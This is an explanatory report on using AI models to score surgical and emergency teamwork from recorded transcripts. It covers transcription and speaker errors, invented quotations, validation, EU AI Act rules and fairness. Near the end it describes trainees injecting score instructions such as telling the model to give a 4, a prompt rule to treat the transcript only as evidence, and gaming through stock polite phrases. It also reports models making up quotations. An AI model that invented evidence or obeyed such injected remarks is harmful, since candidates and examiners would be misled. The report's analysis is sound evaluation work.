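If the average score of new teams rises, the teams may have improved or the model may have become more lenient. The reference performances can't have improved, so a rise in their scores suggests that the scoring system has changed.

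In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays detected four of five version shifts. The pass-mark example suggests why about 20 is a reasonable number. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average change in score across 20 transcripts has a standard error of about 0.13, so a shift of 0.4 points would be easy to detect. With only five transcripts, the standard error would be 0.25 and the programme could easily miss the shift. Scoring each of the 20 transcripts five times before and after the change would reduce the standard error to about 0.06.

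Besides the average change in score, the programme should check whether the teams keep their order, whether the scores are still spread out, and which teams change between passing and failing. The average may stay the same even if a new version scores half the teams higher and half lower, or gives almost every team a 3. If the new scores differ from the old ones, the programme should compare both with the instructors' ratings before correcting anything, because the new version may be more accurate.

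## Invented evidence and words credited to the wrong person

A score can be the same on every run and still be based on words that nobody said or that were credited to the wrong person. The error may come from the speech recogniser, the software that divides the recording between speakers, or the model when it chooses its evidence. An instructor who sees only the final report can't tell which of these caused the error, because all three kinds appear as a plausible line of text beside a score.

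### Wrong words

Professional human transcribers get about 6% of words wrong, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. Garces and colleagues came fairly close to that, with an error rate of 8.9%, by giving every nursing student a headset. Error rates are much higher when one microphone records the whole room.

Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested transcription services on 129 office meetings, each recorded with a single room microphone. About 30% of the speech overlapped. They then repeated the test with added noise, such as muffled voices, doors and keyboards. The table shows the word error rates of three commercial services, and how much those rates rise when words credited to the wrong speaker also count as errors.

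| Service | Quiet: words only | Quiet: words and speakers | Noisy: words only | Noisy: words and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 30% | 34% | 36% | 44% |
| AssemblyAI | 32% | 37% | 40% | 51% |
| Deepgram | 32% | 55% | 50% | 74% |

In the quiet meetings, AssemblyAI and Deepgram recognised words equally well, but Deepgram was far worse at identifying who said them, which a school comparing only word error rates would have missed. The word error rates are probably a little too high, because when two people talk at once, the measure can penalise a transcript for putting their words in a different but equally valid order. Vispute and colleagues also developed a rival system, but its combined error rates, 36% and 51%, were no better than those of ElevenLabs.

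Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, added traffic, crowd and ambulance noise to 99 German emergency dialogues and ran six speech recognisers on them. Word error was about 20 percentage points higher when the noise was louder than the speech than when it was quietest. In crowd noise, "intravenous" was transcribed as "intranasal", which changes how the patient gets the drug. A measure of how close each transcript was to the original in overall meaning hardly fell even in the loudest noise, but each dialogue had about 1,700 words, so a single wrong drug route would barely affect it.

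The dialogues used computer-generated voices, so they don't show how well the recognisers would transcribe frightened or exhausted people. An older test by Luo, Zhou and colleagues, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings* (2024), used 40 recordings of simulated emergencies. The transcripts captured allergies well (F1 of 0.917) but medication poorly (0.577).

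*Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, a study of German psychotherapy sessions, based its model ratings on transcripts with an average word error rate of 27%. Such errors may have little effect on an overall rating of a long conversation, because many other sentences can make up for a garbled one. They are much more likely to distort a NOTSS element score that rests on two or three quotations.

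### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes write fluent text with no basis in the recording. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reviews earlier research on this problem. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported content, and that 38% of these cases were potentially harmful or misleading. Long pauses made the problem worse. In a 2025 study, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40% of recordings that contained no speech. The risk of unsupported text would therefore be higher during the 17 seconds when nobody speaks in the invented gallbladder operation.

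In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with real speech. They ran seven recognisers on companies' calls with investors, and annotators marked words that didn't match the audio. Depending on the recogniser, 21% to 44% of the 3,611 clips had invented words in their transcripts. The rate in a school should be much lower, because the researchers deliberately chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. But invented words also appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost correct, with word error rates as low as 6%, so a low average error rate doesn't rule them out.

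The most common inventions included "okay", "yes" and "thank you". Most of these would do little harm in the minutes of a meeting, but a teamwork rubric rewards them. Suppose the anaesthetist had not replied to the surgeon's plan to open in two minutes, and the recogniser had inserted "Okay". A model would treat the exchange as complete, and might also credit the anaesthetist with confirming the plan.

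Recognisers also lose real acknowledgements. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical documentation, cites tests in which Google's and Amazon's systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them.

Some researchers avoid the problem by correcting transcripts by hand. In *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, Whisper occasionally repeated phrases or found speech in background chatter, and the researchers corrected every transcript before a model scored it. That is reasonable in a study, but it would use up much of the time automatic scoring is supposed to save.

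### Accents and dialects

Recognition errors don't affect all trainees equally. The documentation review reports higher error rates for Black speakers in commercial systems, which often misheard or invented filler words. If the recogniser handles a trainee's accent badly, a clear order may reach the model as nonsense. The model could then mark the trainee down for unclear communication, even though everyone in the room understood the order.

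Training a recogniser on more varied speech probably helps. The best system in the test by Moser and colleagues was a Swiss product trained on thousands of hours of Swiss German and standard German. But the test used synthetic voices, so it didn't measure how well any of the six systems handled real dialects.

A team's average word error rate can hide differences between speakers. Suppose four people say the same number of words, and the recogniser gets 5% wrong for three of them and 20% wrong for the fourth. The team's error rate is 8.75%, about the same as in the study by Garces and colleagues, but the fourth person's words are four times as likely to be wrong as anyone else's. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) calculates the error rate separately for doctors and patients. A training programme could calculate it for each trainee in a sample of recordings and compare trainees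 with different accents.

### Who was speaking

The usual measure of how well software divides a recording between speakers is

diarisation error rate = (missed speech + false alarms + speech credited to the wrong person) / total speech time.

Suppose a recording contains 600 seconds of speech. The software misses 30 seconds, mistakes 12 seconds of noise for speech (a false alarm) and credits 18 seconds to the wrong person. The diarisation error rate includes all three errors, so it is 60/600, or 10%, but only 3% of the speech was credited to the wrong person.

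In *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested five systems on 197 hours of phone calls, meetings and broadcasts. The best, a commercial service called PyannoteAI, had an error rate of 11.2%. Missed speech was the most common error overall, but the missed pieces lasted about a third of a second on average and mostly came from the beginning or end of a longer stretch of speech. An 11% error rate therefore doesn't mean that the system credits 11% of utterances to the wrong person.

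The same service did much worse in the test by Vispute and colleagues, with error rates of 25% on quiet office meetings, 33% with added noise and 69% on recordings of dinner parties. Part of the difference arises because Vispute and colleagues counted small timing errors around the start and end of each turn, which Lanzendörfer and colleagues ignored. Across all the systems that Vispute and colleagues tested, the error rate ranged from 18% to 44% in the quiet meetings and from 30% to 60% in the noisy ones.

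People also find it hard to say exactly when an overlapping remark begins and ends. For *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), research assistants marked the speakers' turns in recordings of council meetings, and two assistants' markings differed by a diarisation error rate of 15%. Both had started from the same automatic draft, which probably made them agree more.

Speech also goes missing when people talk over each other. *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization* (2026) reports an error rate of 12% where one person was speaking and 46% where several were, even though the system had clean samples of each person's voice. Most of the error in the overlapping parts was missed speech. If someone shouts a warning over a colleague in an emergency, the transcript could therefore omit it.

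There is less evidence from medical teams. Alnazawi and Almarhabi describe a 2024 Swiss study that separated speakers with high accuracy, but in debriefings rather than in the exercises themselves. *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics* (De Luca, Longa and Passerini, 2026) uses recordings of clinical staff performing knee replacements on a dummy patient. Three of the staff wore microphones, but the room was so noisy that the researchers still corrected the speaker turns by hand.

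### When a line changes hands

The invented operation continues for another half minute, and the nurse adds a seventh line: "There's a litre in the suction bottle now." The warning is useful because the surgeon had estimated half a litre. If the software credits it to the surgeon, an instructor or model working from the transcript might change the scores as follows, with the nurse and the team scored on a scale like that of NOTSS.

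| Score | Nurse credited with line 7 | Surgeon credited with line 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, exchanging information | 2 | 3 |
| Nurse, exchanging information | 4 | 3 |
| Team, exchanging information | 3 | 3 |

The surgeon scored 2 for reporting the blood loss only when the anaesthetist asked, but crediting the nurse's warning to the surgeon makes the surgeon seem to have volunteered an update. It also removes the best evidence that the nurse spoke up. The team score stays the same because somebody still gave the warning. The sum of the two individual scores doesn't change either, so a team scale based on that sum would not reveal the error. A system can therefore agree well with instructors on team scores and still be unfit to score individuals.

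Small error rates add up when a score rests on several remarks. If the software credits 5% of utterances to the wrong person, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three utterances is wrong is

1 − 0.95³ = 0.14, or about 14%.

If 5% of utterances are credited to the wrong person and each of the 12 NOTSS elements is scored from three different utterances, between one and two elements would contain an error on average. Not every error would change the score, since the other two utterances might be enough to support it. A diarisation error rate of 5% can't be used in this estimate because it is a share of speaking time, and most of it might come from clipped beginnings and endings of utterances.

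The errors are unlikely to be independent, and will probably cluster where people talk over each other or where two colleagues have similar voices. At the same overall error rate, clustered errors affect fewer scores but can make those scores badly wrong. If the software confuses two nurses throughout the bleed, one may get most of the credit for the other's work.

A voice may also be recognised correctly but given the wrong role. If nobody has recorded which voice belongs to the surgeon, a model has to guess from what people say, and it may assume that whoever gives the orders is the surgeon. A nurse who takes charge while the surgeon hesitates could then raise the surgeon's leadership score.

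*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* reports that software can identify roles fairly well even when diarisation is poor. In the noisiest city, its classifier was right 91% of the time because it took a majority vote over several clips of each speaker. But at that accuracy, if errors were independent, it would get at least one role wrong in nearly a third of four-person teams. Majority voting also can't correct a single remark that the software credits to the wrong speaker, and a person's score may depend on that remark.

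A model could still be biased about roles when the speaker labels are correct. It might treat "we need to open now" as good decision making from a surgeon and as overstepping from a nurse. Barker and colleagues' networks matched the expected hierarchy of an operating room, but a model that relied on such stereotypes could also produce networks that match it.

A more informative test would be to swap the role labels in a transcript and score it again. Some changes in the score would be legitimate, because a surgeon and a nurse have different duties. The test should therefore focus on remarks that anyone on the team might make, such as saying that the blood pressure has fallen. Nobody appears to have published such a test for ratings of teams.

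### Quotations that a model makes up

No one appears to have measured how often models invent quotations or events when they rate teams. The Zurich experts noticed errors about speakers but didn't count them. The available figures come from other tasks in which a model had to work from supplied documents, and they vary enormously.

Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, gave Microsoft's Copilot five sets of health research data, such as interviews, and asked it for the main themes with supporting quotations. On average, 58% of the quotations in an output didn't exist in the data, and another 6.5% had altered wording. Copilot also took most of its material from the first two or three pages, although some datasets had more than 150 pages. Of the quotations that human researchers had published from the same studies,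 15% couldn't be matched to the data, though some of these may be genuine because one study had released only 15 of its 54 interviews.

The Copilot test dates from September 2024, and its design probably made the result worse. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, reanalysed one of the five datasets with GPT-4o, giving it one interview at a time and asking for the initial labels and the themes in separate steps. Copilot had produced eight quotations from that dataset, none word for word. GPT-4o produced 273, and De Paoli writes that all link back to the data. Scoring a team on a short exercise should be closer to the GPT-4o test, because the transcript is much smaller than a set of interviews. Scoring a long exercise, or asking for every skill in one prompt, would be more like the Copilot test.

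Models also tend to make up evidence when asked for evidence that doesn't exist. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 35 models answered questions about documents, including trap questions about things that didn't exist. With 32,000 tokens of text and each model at its best settings, only seven made up answers to fewer than 10% of the trap questions, and 17 did so for more than a quarter. The best model, GLM 4.5, did so for 1.2%. With 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. A prompt that requires a quotation for every NOTSS element similarly asks for evidence that doesn't exist if the surgeon had no occasion to show one of the skills during the operation.

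The software around the model may matter too. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found invented content in 40% of answers from ChatGPT and Gemini to questions about a set of documents, but in only 13% of those from Google's NotebookLM, which gives explicit citations. These percentages are very imprecise because each tool gave only 10 to 15 answers.

### Checks and what they miss

Giving each person a microphone is the best protection against mixed-up speakers, but each microphone also picks up people nearby. *VoxCare* therefore counts it as an error when the software confuses the wearer with someone in the background. If the anaesthetist's "I'm calling for blood now" also reaches the nurse's microphone, the transcript may show the nurse repeating it, which looks like a confirmation. A program can flag identical words on two channels at the same moment, but a person may have to listen to tell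 whether both people spoke.

Matching each quotation to the transcript by its words, time and speaker should catch nearly all quotations the model made up. It can't catch words the speech recogniser made up, because those are in the transcript. An "Okay" invented by the recogniser would pass with a matching time, line number and speaker.

A matching rule that is too strict can reject a quotation because the model left out an "um". If the rule accepts any fragment, the model can quote "see where it's coming from" from a surgeon who said "I can't see where it's coming from". A sensible rule would ignore punctuation and capital letters but require whole sentences, so that words such as "not" stay in.

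A programme can look for words that the recogniser invented by running a second recogniser and flagging the differences. Barański and colleagues used such disagreement to find difficult clips. But their seven recognisers tended to invent the same few phrases, so two of them could make the same mistake. Automatic detectors aren't reliable enough to replace listening. The best one that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper caught 59% of the transcripts that contained invented text, and 46% of its alarms were false.

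Role checks compare the speakers in the model's answer with a list of who took part. They work best if the instructor supplies the list, or if everyone states their name and role at the start of the recording. Like the checks in VORTeX, they would not catch the nurse's warning being credited to the surgeon, because the surgeon also took part.

Letting the model answer "not observable" gives it an alternative to inventing evidence. But the model might also give this answer when the surgeon didn't show a needed skill and should have scored a 1, because there is nothing to quote. The prompt should therefore allow "not observable" only for things a transcript can't show, such as eye contact, and keep it separate from "not applicable".

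Playing the cited clip is the most thorough of these checks, because the instructor can hear whether anyone said "okay", whose voice it was and whether they sounded sure. The clip should include a few seconds before and after the quotation, since an answer may make little sense without the question. Checking 12 elements with three quotations each, at 15 seconds per clip, would take nine minutes per surgeon. Before a debriefing, it would be more realistic to play only the clips behind the lowest scores and any that the team disputes. In an examination, that would leave undeserved high scores unchecked.

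A quotation can pass all these checks and still not support the score. The surgeon did say "Not yet" when the nurse offered to get the open set ready. A model could cite this as evidence that the surgeon ignores colleagues, although it was a direct answer to a question and may have been the right decision. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a model picked the same interview quotations as a human researcher but often overgeneralised their meaning.

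Models can also rely too much on obvious words. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) tested how well 14 open models could pick out the words in transcribed speech that showed the speaker's emotion. The best had an F1 of 0.67 on single sentences but 0.41 on passages of five sentences. Common errors included relying on words such as "grateful" and finding emotion in neutral text. Only someone who understands the situation can judge whether a quotation supports the score, so the instructor has to read the model's reason as well as check the quoted words.

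Quotation checks also can't detect what the model has left out. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), two versions of a GPT-4o system both missed 190 (44%) of the interview excerpts that human researchers had selected. The researchers' selection isn't the only reasonable one, but a report on a team could leave out just as much without containing anything false.

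Instructors can check where in the exercise the quotations come from. If they all come from the first few minutes, the model may have missed the rest, as Copilot did with its long documents. To estimate how much a model misses, instructors have to watch a sample of recordings and list the important moments before they see the model's report. They can then count how many of those moments the model found, separately for each role and for good and poor behaviour.

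## What pass-or-fail decisions would require

A team can correct a mistaken report during a debriefing, but a surgeon who gets an undeserved pass in an examination has no reason to point out the mistake. Appeals therefore reveal only the scores that are too harsh, and several of the models that researchers have tested on teams scored too generously.

When few candidates deserve to fail, even a low error rate can mean that many of those who fail should have passed. Suppose 200 surgeons take an examination, 180 of them safe and 20 unsafe. An assessor who wrongly fails 5% of the safe surgeons and catches 70% of the unsafe ones will fail nine safe surgeons and 14 unsafe ones. Nearly four in ten of those who fail (9 of 23) deserved to pass, and six unsafe surgeons go on to operate. With the same error rates in a practice session, nine people would hear some mistaken criticism and six would miss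 advice they needed.

### From words to a decision

Michael Kane, a researcher on educational testing, proposed writing down every claim that leads from what a candidate did to what an examiner decides, and then testing each one. Testers call this a validity argument. On this view, scores are valid only for a particular use, so the same scores may be good enough for a debriefing but not for a licence. The table adapts the idea to the invented gallbladder operation, in which the surgeon got a 2 for exchanging information.

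| Step | Claim about the surgeon | Tests of model scores for teams |
|---|---|---|
| From words to score | What the surgeon said deserves a 2 under the rubric | The most tested step, mostly with weak agreement |
| From score to skill | The 2 reflects how the surgeon shares information, not an accent, a job title or the wording of the prompt | Tested in part, mainly on other kinds of text |
| From skill to other occasions | The surgeon would share information about as poorly in other operations, with other colleagues | Hardly tested |
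| From other occasions to decision | A surgeon at this level shouldn't yet operate alone | Not tested |

Strong evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence for another. In the Japanese study, for example, each pair of paramedic students did a single five-minute exercise. Even perfectly accurate scores would have shown little about how a student works with a different partner or a sicker patient.

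The formula for averaging several raters also works for several exercises. If the score from one exercise had a reliability of 0.40 as a measure of performance across all such exercises, the average of six would have a reliability of 0.80, a common minimum for examinations. Automatic scoring could help, because few schools have enough examiners to score six exercises per candidate. But averaging reduces only the errors that vary between exercises, so if a model consistently scored quiet surgeons too low, their average would also be too low.

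The old drone study is one of the few that compared automatic scores with something other than a rater's opinion, in this case how well the teams flew. But the program scored transcripts of those same missions, so the study doesn't show whether its scores could predict performance on later missions. A hospital could test the third step by having a model score trainees for a year and then comparing the scores with ratings from the trainees' later supervisors. It would have to keep the scores out of any decisions, because if it failed the low scorers, it couldn't find out how they would have done.

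### The standard for human examiners

Airlines in the US Federal Aviation Administration's Advanced Qualification Program must train their instructors specifically to rate crew resource management (CRM) skills as well as flying, and must check periodically that the instructors still apply the same standard. *CRM Assessment* (Baker, 2002), a report for NASA, explains that these ratings help decide whether crews may fly regular services.

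Baker reviewed four ways to train raters. The most effective single method was frame-of-reference training, in which raters see examples of each level of performance, practise scoring and get feedback. Training in how to observe and take notes also had a moderate to large effect, though very few studies measured it. Baker combined the two in "gold standards" training.

Instructors first study the scenario and the standard for each skill. They then practise observing on videos that experts have annotated, and rate at least three performances of each part of the scenario: one excellent, one average and one poor. The trainers compare these ratings with the experts' and explain the differences. In one example, the slats on the front of the wing fail to retract in icing conditions. The experts noted that the captain worked through the checklist while the first officer flew and talked to air traffic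 control.

The report also describes multifacet Rasch analysis, a statistical method that separates crews' ability from each rater's strictness and the difficulty of each scenario and skill. The method can show that an instructor was too harsh with one crew or has trouble rating one skill, but it is cumbersome and its results are hard to explain to instructors.

Baker had only indirect evidence that gold standards training would keep successive classes of instructors consistent. The training's results also depend on which experts set the standard, as the disagreements between the British Airways and Lufthansa panels showed.

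The examiners could give a model a similar test, using performances that nobody used to develop its prompt. They would compare its scores and reasons with the experts', separately for each scenario and skill. They would repeat the test after every change to the system and stop using the model if it failed, as they should with a person who fails.

Three performances per event are too few to approve a model, though they may be enough to train an experienced pilot. If a model correctly fails all of 20 teams that the experts failed, the true rate at which it passes such teams could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 failing teams with no mistakes. The Japanese study had only 32 pairs in total, including both good and poor ones. It is reasonable to test a model for longer than a human examiner because a model's blind spot affects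 everyone it scores, while an examiner's affects only the candidates that examiner sees.

### European law in December 2026

The American rule concerns human instructors, but the European Union regulates the software itself through the AI Act of 2024, which imposes heavier duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses, and its entry for education and vocational training, reproduced in Media & Learning's *AI in Education* (2026), covers systems that "evaluate learning outcomes", including when the results steer a person's learning. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that these systems are classed as high-risk because they can affect the course of someone's working life and repeat old patterns of discrimination.

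The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret that entry more narrowly than its literal wording, which could include scores that only guide a debriefing. The table shows how the guidelines would probably apply to teamwork scoring.

| What the model does | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Gives feedback for a debriefing that never affects a grade | Not high-risk |
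| Writes debriefing reports that an instructor later uses to decide a grade | High-risk |
| Gives or proposes examination scores | High-risk |
| Scores staff training that affects appraisal, promotion or keeping a job | High-risk |
| Flags inconsistent marking by human examiners, for a person to investigate | Exempt |

The last two rows matter for hospitals and airlines. Scoring qualified staff comes under the Act's employment entry rather than the education one, but the duties are similar. The rules are lighter for a model that checks the examiners than for one that helps them assess a candidate.

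Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't change the classification, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its account of the draft. For employment decisions, the European Commission includes cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. A model that only collects quotations for an examiner might qualify for an exemption for preparatory tasks. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating their performance. Sorting a candidate's remarks into good and poor teamwork probably counts as profiling.

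The draft guidelines aren't binding and may change. The consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, according to the e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act* (2026).

The high-risk duties aren't in force yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, mainly because of delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervision. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

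Systems already in use on the new date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

Once the duties apply, suppliers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Suppliers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness may not be enough, since the Greek teachers left much of the error in a wrong mark uncorrected even with the right answers in front of them.

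The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still applies to schools during the delay. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, which would include a decision to fail a candidate in a licence examination.

### Adding voices and faces

In the EU, giving the model sound and video, an obvious improvement to transcript scoring, could make an otherwise legal scoring system illegal. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition in workplaces and education among the practices banned since February 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone this ban.

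The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban on inferring emotion only to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice, face, posture or way of typing. Inferring emotion from written text is not banned. A model would therefore probably be allowed to infer from the words "I can't see where it's coming from" that the surgeon was worried, although the guidelines' example of written text is an article, not a transcript of speech. Inferring this from a shaking voice would fall under the ban.

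A system may detect an obvious feature, such as a raised voice or a frown, as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from it. For example, it could report that the anaesthetist spoke loudly, but not that the anaesthetist panicked. It may also detect fatigue, which counts as a physical state.

This is awkward for teamwork rubrics. The Japanese rubric includes a reassuring tone and demeanour, and NOTSS includes "coping with pressure". A human examiner may judge these from a candidate's face and voice. A general-purpose model applying the same rubric to a video might infer emotions even if the school never asked for emotion recognition. The school would have to reword such items or leave them to a human examiner.

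The European Commission accepts emotion recognition in role-play training, for example for actors or teachers, if the results can't affect anyone's evaluation or certification. A simulated emergency used only for practice seems similar. The system would still be high-risk, because emotion recognition has its own entry in Annex III of the EU AI Act.

The ban also has an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission reads it narrowly. Medical uses have to serve a purpose such as therapy, and safety uses must be strictly necessary to protect life or health. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer may monitor stress among people who work with dangerous machines, but may not use the data to assess their performance. The exception therefore doesn't seem to cover scoring an examination, though a hospital might argue that good teamwork saves lives.

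### Fairness between groups

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some accents, so two candidates who say the same thing may get different scores. A school could test for this by having speakers with different accents record the same script and scoring every recording. Any consistent difference between speakers would come from their voices or the transcripts. Comparing pass rates between groups can't show whether accent affected the scores, because the groups may also differ in experience or training.

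The school should also compare the model's score for each real candidate with a human panel's, and check whether the gap is larger for some groups. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, comparing eight candidates from one group with 32 others gives a standard error of about 0.16 points, so a small programme could easily miss a real difference of 0.2 points. Several schools would have to combine their data to detect a difference that small. If the panel shares the model's bias, this comparison will not reveal it, however many candidates there are.

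These checks may require information about ethnicity or disability, which EU law specially protects. Suppliers of high-risk systems could already use such data to find and correct bias, and the European Parliament and Council extended that permission to the organisations that use the systems. It applies only in exceptional cases, where the data are strictly necessary, and with safeguards.

### Recording, explanation and appeal

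The Zurich study left out the speakers' names, but an examination can't, because the examiners need to know who said what. The school will usually need a legal basis other than consent for using this personal data. EU data protection law requires consent to be freely given, and trainees who can't qualify without a recording are hardly free to refuse. The school should also tell everyone on the recording, including colleagues who aren't candidates, who will hear it, how long the school will keep it and whether it goes to an outside company.

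Practice recordings should not be used in examinations. Trainees who think a practice session might count later have a reason to hide the confusion they need to discuss in the debriefing. Using debriefing reports for grades would also make the system high-risk under the draft guidelines.

A candidate who fails needs to know why. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people have a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and they consider that the decision seriously harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need such an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

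It is unclear whether a trainee can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, which lawmakers did not postpone. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027.

A model's one-sentence reason for a score is a poor explanation, because the model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with the score. The candidate should get the transcript and the clips behind each low score, along with the rubric, the prompt and the model version. If a human examiner also scored the candidate, the candidate should see the score the examiner gave before the examiner saw the model's.

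Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles candidates to an explanation but not a new score, so they also need a way to appeal. Because running the same model again would repeat its bias, an examiner who hasn't seen the first score should mark the recording. The school should also have recordings from a random sample of candidates who passed marked in the same way, since those candidates won't appeal.

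### Learning what the model rewards

Trainees who know that a model will score them have a reason to learn what raises their scores. The paramedic and counselling studies of 2025 and 2026 suggest that polite phrases and an orderly structure may earn extra credit, and the anchoring experiment suggests that mentioning an earlier score can influence a grade. None of these studies involved people trying to raise their own scores, so they don't show how often trainees would exploit these weaknesses.

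Everything a trainee says during the exercise goes into the prompt, so a trainee could try to influence the score by remarking that the team got top marks last time or by telling the model to give a 4. A person listening to the recording would notice this at once, but a fully automatic system might not. The prompt can instruct the model to treat the transcript only as evidence, and a separate check can flag remarks about scores, but a school should test both safeguards with people trying to get around them.

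Constant narration is harder to deal with, because some narration is good practice. Saying "I'm calling for blood now" keeps the team informed. But a rubric that counts call-outs would also reward a trainee who announces every small action, even though this may make it harder for others to hear a warning.

Researchers could measure this weakness by adding stock phrases such as "Thank you, everyone, let's share our concerns" to existing transcripts, without changing any decisions. Human experts and the model would then score both versions. If the model's scores rose more than the experts', trainees could gain marks without working better together.

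If a school uses the same model for practice and for the examination, trainees can try out phrases repeatedly to learn which ones raise the score. Candidates also learn the preferences of human examiners, but those differ between examiners. Keeping the rubric secret would be unfair, because candidates need to know what the school expects. The school can publish the rubric, change the scenarios and use a different model for the examination, although different models may also score polite phrases too highly.

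### Human examiners and teams that nobody assesses

Supporters of automation can fairly object that human examiners might fail many of these tests too. The airline studies showed that even experienced captains can disagree about whether the same pilot should pass. Examiners also find some accents hard to follow and like to hear certain phrases, and few candidates get a full explanation of why they failed.

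Schools could compare the model with their current examiners by giving both the same unseen recordings and having a separate expert panel set the standard. They would count how many unsafe teams each passes and how many safe teams each fails. If the model made fewer errors of both kinds across all groups of candidates, it would be hard to defend excluding it on grounds of accuracy. Schools would still have to address legal responsibility and the risk that candidates would game the model.

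Refusing automation also carries a risk where there are no examiners to spare. The alternative to an imperfect model may be no assessment at all, and a hospital may not find out that a team works badly together until a patient is harmed. Such a hospital could have a model score practice sessions and use the results to decide which teams an instructor visits first. A mistake would lead to an unnecessary visit or a delay, and nobody would lose a licence. Because models are often lenient, the instructor should also visit some of the teams with high scores.
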